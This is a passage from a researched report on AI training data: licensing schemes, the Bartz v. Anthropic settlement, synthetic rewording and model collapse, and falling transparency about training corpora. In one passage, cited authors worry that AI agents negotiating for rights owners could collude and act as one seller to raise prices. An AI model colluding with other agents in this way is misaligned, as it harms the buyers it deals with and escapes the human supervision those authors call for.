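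Extended collective licensing suits books very well, including orphan works, because nobody has to find an owner before using the work. It suits web text much less well because the collecting society must represent a substantial number of the writers concerned. No society represents people who write product reviews or forum posts, so nobody can sign the agreement that the law would extend.

A statutory licence needs no collecting society, because the legislature grants the permission. American law lets streaming services use any song under one blanket licence, at rates set by a panel of royalty judges. The services pay a non-profit body, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which finds the songwriters and publishers. In 2021 the services gave it about $424 million in past royalties that they had been unable to match to owners. The law eventually lets the collective divide unclaimed money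 among known copyright owners by market share, so large music publishers gain most from unclaimed songs. In December 2025 a committee appointed by the Indian government proposed a mandatory licence for AI training. Any such scheme would also have to settle who gets unclaimed money, among far more owners.

The trust idea comes from asbestos litigation. Manufacturers faced so many claims, including from people who hadn't yet fallen ill, that Congress added special rules to the bankruptcy code in 1994. A bankrupt company pays into a trust, which takes over present and future claims and pays them by a fixed schedule. A court appoints a representative for future claimants, and 75% of the present claimants who vote must approve the plan. A similar trust for training data could pay authors who learn years later that a developer used their work. But Anthropic and OpenAI are not bankrupt, and Congress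 would probably have to pass a new law to let a solvent developer put unwilling owners' claims into a trust. Those owners would lose their right to refuse.

### Who gets paid

Direct deals favour large holders partly because a developer can spread the cost of one negotiation over a whole archive, but they can also reach individuals through a publisher. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors 5,000 dollars per older non-fiction title, split equally between author and publisher, for a three-year training licence that each author could decline. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis made its own AI deal that year without asking its authors, many of whom had signed over their copyright. What individuals get therefore depends heavily on their publishing contract, often signed years before anyone thought of AI training.

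Forum users are in a weaker position. Reddit earned about 9% of its revenue from licensing data to OpenAI, according to a 2025 report that Fagan cites. The users who wrote the posts receive none of that money, because Reddit's terms let it license their writing to others. Small sites get no licensing revenue if nobody approaches them.

Even under fairer contracts, the sums per person would be tiny. A book of 100,000 words has about 130,000 tokens, so the HarperCollins price comes to nearly 4 cents a token. At that rate, the 5.93 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 mixture would cost about 230 billion dollars, which no developer would pay for text. If a developer instead divided 1 billion dollars equally among the tokens, a post of 1,000 tokens would earn 17 cents, and the writer of 200 such posts would earn about 34 dollars. A platform could perhaps add that to a user's account cheaply, but a developer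 that had to identify the person, check the ownership and send a payment would spend much of the money on administration.

### The Bartz settlement

Bartz v. Anthropic combined scattered claims after the copying. Three authors sued in 2024, and Judge Alsup later allowed them to represent the owners of the books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries. Anthropic settled for 1.5 billion dollars. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but didn't have to retrain its models. The settlement covers only past conduct, so it doesn't license the books for future training.

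The Anthropic settlement covers more than 482,000 books and pays about $3,000 for each, before fees. By July 2026, authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). That is a high share for so many works, and most owners only had to submit a form. Nobody claimed the other 43,000 or so, although their owners had registered the copyrights and the payment was substantial. Some owners may have chosen not to claim, but many are probably dead, dissolved or unaware of the settlement. The unclaimed share would be far larger in a scheme that paid 17 cents for unregistered posts.

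Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies. Duplicates account for part of the difference, and so do the conditions for joining the class:

- The book had to have an ISBN or ASIN, the standard numbers that publishers and Amazon use.
- Its owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- Registration also had to come before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication.

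These conditions left out many foreign authors, whose countries don't require registration, and many self-published writers who had never registered their books. They also left out books that Anthropic had bought and scanned, since Alsup had approved the practice.

The settlement's conditions follow from the rules on statutory damages, which made the case worth bringing. An owner who registered a work in time can claim between 750 and 30,000 dollars for it, or up to 150,000 dollars if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 works, Anthropic could have owed between about 360 million and 72 billion dollars. The settlement pays roughly four times the minimum. Without statutory damages, each author would have had to prove an actual loss, perhaps the price of one copy.

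Good records mattered as much as the law. The pirate libraries had catalogues, the books had identifying numbers, and the Copyright Office had a register of owners, so lawyers could match the pirated books to their owners. Web text has almost no such records. Few bloggers register their posts, and a crawl records a page's address but not its author, so a class of forum users would be much harder to define, notify and pay.

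Even registered books caused disputes, because several people may have a share in one title. According to the settlement's website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, claimants who can't agree on how to divide a payment should first try to settle the matter themselves and then take it to a court-appointed special master. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. She rejected complaints that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). The administrator scheduled the first payments, about 70% of each award, for the week of 23 November. The rest will follow when Anthropic pays its last instalment, and payments for books still in dispute will come in a later round.

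### Can a market reach small owners?

Rightsholders who think licensing is feasible point to the deals already signed. Hendrix describes a brief from the Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency, which argues that training licences are workable. New tools also make it easier for small sites to ask for payment. In 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system that lets a site set a price per page request and have its server demand payment from AI crawlers. The same year, a group of web companies launched Really Simple Licensing, a format for putting licence terms in robots.txt, along with a collective that any site can join for free, which could let a developer sign one agreement instead of thousands.

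These tools bring websites together, but many websites don't own what they publish. A freelancer can't set a price for their article on a newspaper's website. Payment also depends on crawlers stopping when asked, and on the site having content that developers can't get free elsewhere. Most small owners would set a price and find no buyers.

The two sides are mostly talking about different text. Licensing works reasonably well for the few thousand publishers and platforms that hold most of the valuable closed material and refuse crawlers most often. It reaches individuals only through a publisher, platform or collecting society. This gap does little damage to a corpus if developers may use the work of anyone who hasn't objected, since few individuals object. It would do serious damage under an opt-in rule, because the people whom licensing can't reach write most of the everyday prose that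 openly licensed corpora lack.

Under Fagan's three-part test, the law should step in where content is valuable, its withdrawal is likely and bargaining has failed. In those cases, Fagan would offer a standard, non-exclusive licence with a set payment, which the producer could accept or ignore. Fair use would still cover everything else. The US Copyright Office took a similar position in a May 2025 report, which recommended letting the market develop and considering extended collective licences only for kinds of work where the market had failed.

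The test is meant to avoid payments for text that would exist anyway. Fagan sorts producers by how close they are to ceasing to publish. A university, a government agency or a large newspaper with several sources of income will probably keep publishing, so it needs no help. A specialist site that lives on advertising may close or put up a paywall if readers get their answers from a chatbot.

Measurements of crawler blocking fit this sorting badly. Fagan expects well-funded producers to keep their content open, but large news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than small sites do. They refuse because they can hope for a deal, not because they are about to close, so a rule aimed at fragile producers would recover little of the text that developers are currently losing. It might still prevent a later loss if specialist sites would otherwise disappear. Deciding who qualifies would also be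 hard, because every producer has a reason to say that it is about to withdraw.

Jurcys and Fenwick propose AI agents that would negotiate for owners, to reduce the cost of bargaining. An agent could handle an offer of 17 cents, which is too small to be worth a human negotiator's time. It could also express an owner's preferences beyond price, such as allowing a medical model, but not a commercial chatbot, to use a story.

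Jurcys and Fenwick worry that the agents may fail to coordinate, clash or collude, and they want legal rules and human institutions to supervise them. Collusion is a particular risk for ordinary web text, where owners' agents could raise prices by acting as one seller. Agents could make bargaining cheaper, but that wouldn't establish who owns a work. If a freelancer's agent and a newspaper's agent both offered the same article, the developer would need a register or a judge's ruling to know whom to pay. The Bartz lawyers could start from a public register for half a million books, and they still needed a special master for the disputes.

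## Do rights problems push developers toward synthetic data?

Licensing deals seldom include the individuals who write most everyday prose, so a developer who wants more of it could have a model write it. Developers already train on trillions of tokens of synthetic data for several reasons, and only some involve ownership.

### How developers make synthetic text

The simplest way to make synthetic data is to have a model write from a prompt. Microsoft's Phi-1.5, a small model from 2023, was trained mostly on textbooks that another model had written. It matched the test scores of much larger models, according to *It's All Training* (2026), which describes a newer corpus called SYNTH. SYNTH started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model wrote questions that each passage could answer, followed by reasoning and an answer. A model that gets the same request many times tends to write nearly the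 same thing, so the software randomly varied six features, including the question's difficulty and the kind of person asking it. A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. The finished corpus had almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages.

Developers can also have a model, called the generator, reword pages they already hold, for example as encyclopedia articles or as questions and answers. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes using the Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B to reword good but not top-rated pages from 110 Common Crawl releases, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens.

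In distillation, a weaker model trains on the outputs of a stronger one. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a training set in which Qwen3 and DeepSeek models turned maths and science material into multiple-choice questions with step-by-step answers. Rewording a page can also involve some distillation, because the generator may add information from its own training that the page doesn't contain.

### What happens to a page

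*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) compares several rewordings of "5 Facts About Gallipoli", a web page about the First World War campaign. Common Crawl copied the page in September 2015. Suppose its owner has since closed the site to AI crawlers.

RePro trains a small generator with rewards for both quality and faithfulness to the original. Yu and Xiong also trained a generator with the quality reward alone. An older method, ReWire, prompts a much larger model to write an improved version.

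| | Original | RePro | ReWire | Quality reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures for five nationalities | Deaths | Kept, as "casualties" | Kept, as deaths | Kept, as "estimates" of deaths |
| Start of the campaign | 1915 | 1915 | 19 February 1915 | 19 May 1915 |
| Added material | – | "Initial advances" by the Allies | An archduke's assassination, named battles, Churchill's resignation | The aims of the campaign and the month it ended |
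| Web address and crawl date | Present | Gone | Gone | Gone |

All three rewordings keep the figures, but RePro's version is less exact because military casualties normally include the wounded. The date in the last column is wrong. The Allied troops landed on 25 April, the day that ANZAC Day marks, and the naval attack began in February. A reader who saw only this version couldn't tell that the death toll came from the page and the date from the generator.

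Across 30,000 texts, RePro's rewordings kept 95% of the originals' key points, and the other methods omitted many more. If each point had an independent 95% chance of being kept, a page with ten key points would have about a 60% chance of keeping them all. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rewording pages as Wikipedia articles also shortened them from an average of 1,243 tokens to 708, partly because the generator had to stop at 1,024.

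The web address and crawl date had leaked into the original page's text. Developers normally store these details alongside the text, and could copy them into the record for each reworded version. If they don't, they can't honour a later refusal. Fan and colleagues and the Apertus team removed restricted pages by matching web addresses, which is impossible once the addresses are gone. Fan and colleagues' search for shared runs of 50 words would also miss most reworded articles.

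### How much of a corpus is synthetic?

| Model | Size of corpus or mixture | Synthetic text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KORMo | 3.46 trillion tokens | 1 trillion from one set of reworded web pages, plus smaller sets | At least 29% |
| Trinity Large | 20 trillion tokens | Over 8 trillion generated | About 40%, if all of it went into the mixture |
| Baguettotron | Almost 80 billion tokens | SYNTH | All |

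*KORMo* (2025), the report on a Korean model, includes a table that marks each dataset as synthetic or not and names its generator. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the amount of synthetic data by source: about 6.5 trillion tokens from web text, 1 trillion from text in other languages and 0.8 trillion from code. Trinity trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from the mixture.

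Reports differ in how easily readers can calculate the share of synthetic data. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic data among the ingredients of an 8.2-trillion-token corpus, but makes its share harder to calculate. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives the token count and number of repeats for every source in Soofi S's training run of about 27 trillion tokens, so readers can calculate the share.

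KORMo and Trinity used far more synthetic text than a developer would need just to replace what refusals have removed from typical corpora, which was 8% in Fan and colleagues' experiment. Some developers may be preparing for more refusals, but this would explain only part of the difference.

### The reasons developers give

In Yu and Xiong's experiment, quality filtering caused most of the shortage of good text that they cite. Their filter kept the best 7.2 billion of 72 billion tokens of web text, regardless of who owned them. Almost two thirds (63.5%) of RePro's high-quality rewordings came from pages that the filter had rejected. Rewording therefore recovered text that the developers already had, but it can't recover a page that a crawler never collected.

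Repeating a small amount of text is a poor substitute for more unique text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a small model averaged 43.6% on nine tests when it had only 0.4 billion tokens of natural text to repeat, and 48.4% when it had as much unique text as it could use.

Some languages have too little text for reasons other than refusals. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes translating English pages into twelve Indian languages, then checking the translations and rewriting those that failed. These translations and natural text in Indian languages made up 10% of a 100-billion-token training run.

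Synthetic text can also be better training data than web text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated over a trillion tokens to compare methods. Models trained on web pages reworded as tables, maths problems, tutorials and lists of common questions consistently outperformed models trained on carefully filtered web text. Synthetic text can also include the reasoning that web pages seldom spell out. When the SYNTH team removed the reasoning from their corpus and left the questions and answers, multiple-choice scores hardly changed, but scores on open-ended questions fell from 24.3% to 22.0%.

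Rewording text is cheap compared with licensing it, but not compared with crawling it for free. Yu and Xiong needed 727 hours on one high-end chip to train their smallest generator and reword 72 billion tokens. At an assumed 2 dollars an hour, that is about 2 cents per million tokens. HarperCollins's offer to its authors works out to about 38,000 dollars per million tokens, nearly two million times as much. This comparison makes rewording look better than it is, since a licensed book may contain something the developer doesn't already have. But it suggests that if courts made developers pay for text, many would try rewording what they had before buying more.

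Few sources name rights problems as a reason for using synthetic data. *It's All Training* states that some site owners have acted to keep their text out of training and that most laboratories have therefore diversified their sources, including into synthetic data, but it doesn't test this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says part of synthetic data's appeal is that it avoids the unclear law on scraping. A company facing copyright suits has reason not to write that it generated text to replace protected works, so the lack of this explanation in most technical reports is weak evidence that rights don't matter.

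### What would show that rights were the cause?

Each motive predicts a different pattern:

| Main motive | Where synthetic text should be most common |
|---|---|
| Refusals | News, medicine and other subjects where many sites refuse, with a rise after mid-2023 |
| Shortage of text | Languages and subjects with few pages |
| Better teaching material | Maths, code and science |

The technical reports don't compare synthetic shares with refusal rates by subject, but what they describe fits the last two rows better than the first. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), for example, lists news, clinical guidelines and medical textbooks among its natural sources, while its fully synthetic data consists of tasks and their solutions. The timing also fits the rights explanation poorly. Phi-1.5 appeared in September 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI published GPTBot's name, so work on it must have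 begun before most refusals.

A comparison by subject could still miss an effect of rights. A model can't generate accurate news about events that its data doesn't cover, so a developer who lost access to newspapers would gain little from synthetic news. The developer might generate more maths instead to keep the corpus large. Comparing developers would be a better test. Researchers could check whether developers who honour refusals use more synthetic data than similar developers who don't, and whether their share of synthetic data rose after large sites closed to crawlers.

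The closest evidence comes from developers who restrict themselves to text they may clearly use. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, built a 211-billion-token corpus mainly from openly licensed, public-domain and government text. Strictly permissive sources contain little reasoning and few conversations, so they added a lot of synthetic data to fill the gap. But they also cite evidence that synthetic data improves models generally, and ordinary web text contains little written-out reasoning too, so developers without this restriction may also have reason to add it.

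*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, is similarly ambiguous. The model's raw code files come only from permissively licensed projects, but the stated reason for adding synthetic code is diversity, which matters most for smaller models. Permission rules therefore seem to increase the use of synthetic data in some projects, but other factors adequately explain its heavy use in models such as Trinity.

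### Does training on model output harm models?

Model collapse is the loss of quality when models train on the output of earlier models. In 2024 Shumailov and co-authors trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output instead of real data. Rare events disappeared and the models' behaviour narrowed, as *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises.

A small calculation shows why rare facts go first. Suppose one document in a corpus of a million mentions a village election. A model that has learned the corpus perfectly then writes a million new documents, each with a one-in-a-million chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them does is:

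(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

If the next model trains only on the new documents, it can't learn about the election. After three generations, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 63%. A fact that appeared in 20 of the original documents would almost certainly survive.

Gerstgrasser and co-authors (2024) avoided collapse by keeping the real data and adding each generation's output to it. In the example, the original document would stay in the corpus, so the election could not disappear. Researchers still disagree about how far this protects models. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes one view, that accumulating data only delays collapse, so developers may need fresh real data in every round. *Context Collapse* covers a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows.

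*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple statistical model if synthetic data fully replaces real data. After T generations, the expected distance between the model's distribution and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least:

1 − exp(−T² × d / (128π × n))

Here d measures how complex the data is and n is the smallest sample in any generation. If n is a thousand times d, the formula gives a minimum loss of 0.02% after 10 generations, 2.5% after 100 and 92% after 1,000. The actual loss could be much larger. Keeping even 1% real data changes the result.

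Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term when a model's error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural text. But a developer who has run out of good natural text can't add more of it, so synthetic text is worth adding if it makes the model better than the natural text alone would.

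By this standard, reworded text does well over a single round. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which covers about 600 models with up to 3 billion parameters, reports that mixing reworded pages with natural text need not make a model worse, while textbook-style synthetic text showed signs of collapse. Yu and Xiong scored small models on a scale where guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1. Models trained on natural text alone scored 0.190, those trained on RePro's rewordings alone scored 0.202, and those trained on both scored 0.217. Doubling the natural text by accepting lower-quality pages gave only 0.189.

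SYNTH is a harder test because it contains no natural text. A 600-million-parameter model trained on it scored at least 16 points higher on multiple-choice benchmarks than matching models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs. But the SYNTH models did much worse than a similar-sized Qwen model on benchmarks that reward broad knowledge of the web, which is consistent with SYNTH's narrow set of source articles.

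Checking synthetic data becomes more important over several rounds of training. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that keeps all earlier data, attaches verified answers to new examples and restarts each round from the same base model, so errors in one model don't pass directly to the next. This should work best where software or experts can check the answers, as in maths. It would help less with the village election.

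*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that model collapse typically appears within a few generations when each round of training gets too little fresh real data. Refusals by rights holders could make this worse, because they cut off new writing first. If reputable publishers close their sites while more of the open web comes from models, developers will find it harder to collect recent human-written text. They can label the synthetic text they generate themselves, but they can't reliably identify synthetic text in a crawl.

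### Who supplied the words?

Synthetic text can carry a generator's errors and unknown sources into many models. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of that model's 12.5-trillion-token corpus comes from datasets released by NVIDIA, which include natural as well as synthetic text. One of them, Nemotron-CC-v2.1, contains pages reworded by Qwen3, and A.X K2 also trained on it. Alibaba hasn't published Qwen3's training corpus, so an auditor with a complete list of Motif 3's datasets still wouldn't know what had shaped part of the text.

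Synthetic data also brings its own conditions. Any publicly released model trained on the NVIDIA dataset described in *EngGPT2* must follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that most commercial AI services forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models. A developer who generates text to avoid dealing with a million writers may instead have to meet the terms of a few AI companies. This reduces transaction costs but allows a competitor to refuse permission.

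Nguyen and colleagues try to keep the legal position clear by accepting synthetic instruction data only if both the source material and the generator have permissive licences. A permissive licence establishes what users may do with a generator, but not whether its developer had permission to use the text it was trained on. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), a law article, proposes that the legal status of a model trained on synthetic data should depend on how the generator of that data was trained. The proposal borrows from an American rule that can exclude evidence derived from an illegal search. If courts adopted it, a developer's legal risk could depend on records that only another company holds.

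Rewording a restricted article doesn't clearly avoid copyright either, because the developer still has to copy the article into the generator.

Rewriting text before training also makes unauthorised use much harder to detect. Owners can test a model by checking whether it predicts their text unusually well, because models partly memorise what they train on. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, gave one version of Llama 2 extra training on Wikipedia articles and another version extra training on the same articles rewritten in a lyrical style. They then ran a standard detection test on both models using the original articles. The test scored 1.000 on the first model and 0.539 on the second, where 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means guessing. With the test set to wrongly flag 5% of unused articles, it correctly flagged all the used articles for the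 first model and 4% for the second.

The experiment probably exaggerates both results, because a model memorises a small set of extra articles better than most pages in a huge corpus, and lyrical prose is further from the original than a typical rewording. Li and colleagues recover part of the signal by finding which of 23 writing styles the model continues most confidently, rewriting the owner's articles in that style, and running the test on the new versions. The method needs no access to the developer's records, but the owner must already suspect a particular model and be able to query it many times.

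## Do scattered rights lead developers to document their data less?

Rights owners can most easily identify which models to suspect of using their work by reading developers' lists of sources. Publishing such a list therefore helps possible plaintiffs, which gives developers a reason to publish less.

### The price of naming a source

At the statutory minimum of 750 dollars per work, a developer that trained on 100,000 registered American books without permission would owe 75 million dollars if it lost a lawsuit. If naming the collection raised the owners' chance of suing and winning from 10% to 30%, it would cost the developer an extra 15 million dollars on average. Most of the benefit of naming it would go to researchers, auditors and the owners, who don't pay for it.

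The figures are invented, but the number of owners also matters in real cases. A developer that uses one publisher's archive can buy a licence and then safely name the archive. Nobody can license a corpus drawn from millions of sites, so any complete and truthful list of its sources will include owners who never gave permission.

Scattered ownership also reduces the legal risk of naming sources, because a blogger whose posts are worth 17 cents won't sue. The powerful plaintiffs are newspapers, record companies and authors whom a court allows to sue as a group. Most of the risk therefore comes from owners who could sue no matter how the remaining rights were divided.

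Not disclosing training data doesn't remove the legal risk either. A chatbot may reproduce a passage that the rights holder recognises, and once a lawsuit is under way, a court can order the developer to hand over its records.

### What Meta stopped listing

Meta's Llama models are the closest thing to a test case. In February 2023 Meta published a paper on the first Llama with a table showing how much each of seven sources contributed to training. Filtered Common Crawl pages made up 67% and books 4.5%. The paper named Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that later disappeared from the web, as one of two book sources. On 7 July 2023 three writers, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta and cited that passage as evidence that it had copied their work.

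Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2. Its report described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources, with nothing from Meta's own products. In the Llama 3.1 report of July 2024, Meta explained in detail how it had cleaned its web pages and gave rough shares for categories such as code and general knowledge, but it did not bring back the list of named sources. In *What Carries Forward*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored how well Meta had documented the three releases. The score for documenting how it acquired data fell from 2 to 1 to 0, out of 7, while the score for documenting how it processed data went from 3 to 0 and back to 3.

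The writers sued Meta before it published the Llama 2 report, which fits the theory, but Meta must have written most of the report by then. It may have been reacting to the general risk of lawsuits, since Getty Images had already sued the image-model developer Stability AI, and other writers had sued OpenAI in June 2023. But competitors also gave other reasons for becoming more secretive. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it left its dataset out of the GPT-4 report in March 2023.

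The writers' case itself, which Meta later won, offers better evidence of motive. Court filings made public in early 2025 include an internal Meta email about using LibGen, a pirate library. The email's author proposed several ways to reduce the legal risk, including not disclosing that Meta had used LibGen. That is direct evidence of a plan to conceal a source, but LibGen would have been just as awkward to name if one publisher had owned every book in it. The email is therefore better evidence about piracy than about scattered rights.

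### Forty-one models, 24 requirements

In an October 2026 audit, Islam and Zaman checked the documents for 41 model releases from 17 families against 24 yes-or-no requirements about pretraining, the main stage of training. One requirement, for example, was that the developer give the size of the corpus. The average score was 8.90 out of 24, and no release scored above 18.

The 27 "open-weight" releases in the sample, whose developers let anyone download the finished model, averaged 5.19 points. The 14 "open-source" releases, whose developers also share training code and data or enough information to rebuild them, averaged 16.07. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, because sharing data and code earns a release points and also classifies it as open-source.

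The changes over time are more informative. Each row gives the scores of successive releases in one family:

| Family | Group | Scores out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Open-weight | 10, 6, 8 |
| Falcon | Open-weight | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Phi | Open-weight | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| Gemma | Open-weight | 5, 5, 4 |
| Qwen | Open-weight | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| Mistral | Open-weight | 1, 1, 3 |
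| OLMo | Open-source | 15, 17, 17 |
| K2 | Open-source | 17, 15 |
| Marin | Open-source | 16, 16 |

Of the 24 steps from one release to the next, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Later releases lost credit for 38 items and gained it for 28. OLMo 3's total stayed the same because it gained credit for its account of crawling, subject mix and hardware but lost it for three other items, including the computing power used in the final run.

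Most of the net decline needs an explanation other than fear of lawsuits, which should have made developers vaguer mainly about where their text came from. Items on processing and computing power account for 23 of the 38 losses and 15 of the 28 gains, or 8 of the 10 net losses. Details such as the number of chips in a data centre would be of little use to a newspaper's lawyers.

The low scores fit the theory better. Among the open-weight releases, 23 of 27 met the requirement to report corpus size, which exposes nobody to a lawsuit. Five met the requirement to explain how the developer had acquired its data, and only one met the requirement to name its main public datasets. A score that starts near zero can't fall much, which may be why most of the losses are on other requirements. However, none of the 27 met the requirement to report the mix of subjects, even though that information identifies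 no owner.

No release in either group met the requirement on overlap between training data and test questions. Some developers reported overlap for selected tests, but not for all the tests they used. Fear of rightsholders probably doesn't explain this, because reporting the percentage of overlapping questions wouldn't identify anyone, and some of these developers publish their whole corpus.

Islam and Zaman caution that a lost point doesn't prove that a developer withheld anything on purpose. A developer who kept the same data but didn't mention it would also lose the point. They used a language model for the first round of scoring, then both checked every entry, and the second checker could see the earlier decisions. The sample probably leans toward well-documented models, since a release normally needed a technical report to be included. It leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude.

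### The companies behind closed models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a survey that began in 2023, includes closed models. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data to how people use the finished model. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 41.

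The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the drop comes from a harder test, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the team had tightened others. Companies also cooperated less, with only seven reporting on their own practices, down from 14 the year before.

These are the shares of indicators that each company met on three subjects:

| Company | Acquiring data | Properties of the data | Computing power |
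|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% | 22% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% | 11% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% | 26% |

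Most companies were about as secretive about computing power as about data. Only IBM disclosed its licensed sources, although the press has reported many licensing deals. A developer has little reason to fear a lawsuit over text it has paid for, so it must have some other reason for not naming the source, perhaps a confidentiality clause or a wish to keep rivals from approaching the same seller.

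Wan and colleagues think that copyright litigation discourages companies from being open about training data. But pressure on the whole industry can't explain why IBM met every indicator on data and Mistral met none. They attribute the variation mainly to each company's own choice.

### Other reasons to say little

A training mixture is valuable because finding a good one takes work. The Olmo 3 team trained many very small models to find theirs, and a competitor who reads the result can copy it without repeating that work. California now requires developers to describe their training data publicly, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) examined the responses from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed that its data may include copyrighted and public-domain material, and Anthropic's answer was similar. Goodwin reads these answers as an attempt to satisfy the law without revealing trade secrets.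 A developer afraid of lawsuits could give the same answers, so we can't determine the motive from the wording.

Competition explains more of this secrecy than legal risk does. Most developers hide their hardware, filters and licensed data sources as well as their unlicensed ones. Competition gives them a reason to hide all of these, whereas legal risk gives them a reason to hide only the unlicensed sources.

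Documentation also takes work, and one company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report. Workload probably matters for measuring test overlap, which means comparing trillions of tokens with dozens of tests. It is a poor explanation for leaving out a list of seven sources, since Meta had already shown it could publish one. Some of the organisations that document their data best are also among the smallest.

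A developer with clear rights to its data may be more willing to publish. Bria, an image-model company, trains only on licensed pictures and describes its data openly. A team that already plans to publish its corpus also has a reason to choose text it can defend. But self-selection doesn't fully explain which developers disclose their data. The Olmo 3 and Apertus teams used web pages belonging to millions of people without asking them, and they published the data anyway. Both are non-profit projects, which makes them less attractive to sue. IBM has plenty of money and still met every indicator on data. Like the other two companies at the top of the index, it sells mainly to businesses, which may insist on knowing what they are buying.

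### Wrong labels and vanished datasets

Some records are poor even though nobody is hiding anything. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) reports an audit of 44 collections containing 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The researchers traced the datasets to their origins and compared the licences they found with the labels on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the labels were wrong.

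Divided ownership makes such mistakes likely. One collection might combine quiz questions drawn from Wikipedia, film reviews by a website's users and answers written by a commercial chatbot, each on different terms. The uploader often owns none of these and has to choose a single label. If each of ten parts had a 90% chance of carrying the right licence, the chance that all ten were right would be 35%. Carelessness also plays a part, since an uploader can mislabel a dataset that has only one owner. The audit covered fine-tuning data, so its error rates may not apply to web text, which usually has no licence label.

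A correct record is of limited use if the data disappears. Books3 went offline in August 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group, so nobody can reassemble the training data listed in Meta's table without finding a pirated copy. The removal of Books3 also makes it hard to repeat experiments such as Han and colleagues' comparison of models with and without it.

Taking down the public copy doesn't remove the text from models already trained on it, or from developers' private copies. Newcomers and auditors lose access while established companies keep the benefit. Court settlements can have a similar effect, as when Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated files. Destroying them protects the authors but also removes the best evidence of what the company had collected.

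Developers also withdraw datasets for reasons other than copyright. LAION took down its list of nearly six billion image links in December 2023 after researchers found that some led to images of child sexual abuse, and it published a cleaned version the following year. Studies that used the first version are hard to repeat exactly, for a reason unrelated to how many people owned the images.

### The EU's public summary

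Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. The summary is supposed to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, although the European Commission also has to take trade secrets into account. The Commission issued the form that companies must fill in and calls it a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

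| Part of the form | What the company has to give |
|---|---|
| Size of the text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether it has such licences, and for what kinds of content |
| Crawled data | Names of its crawlers, the collection period and the main domains |
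| User data | Which of its services supplied the data |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Processing | How it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content |

The upper limit of the middle range for text is 10,000 times the lower limit. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises these ranges because the think tank had wanted exact figures for size and composition.

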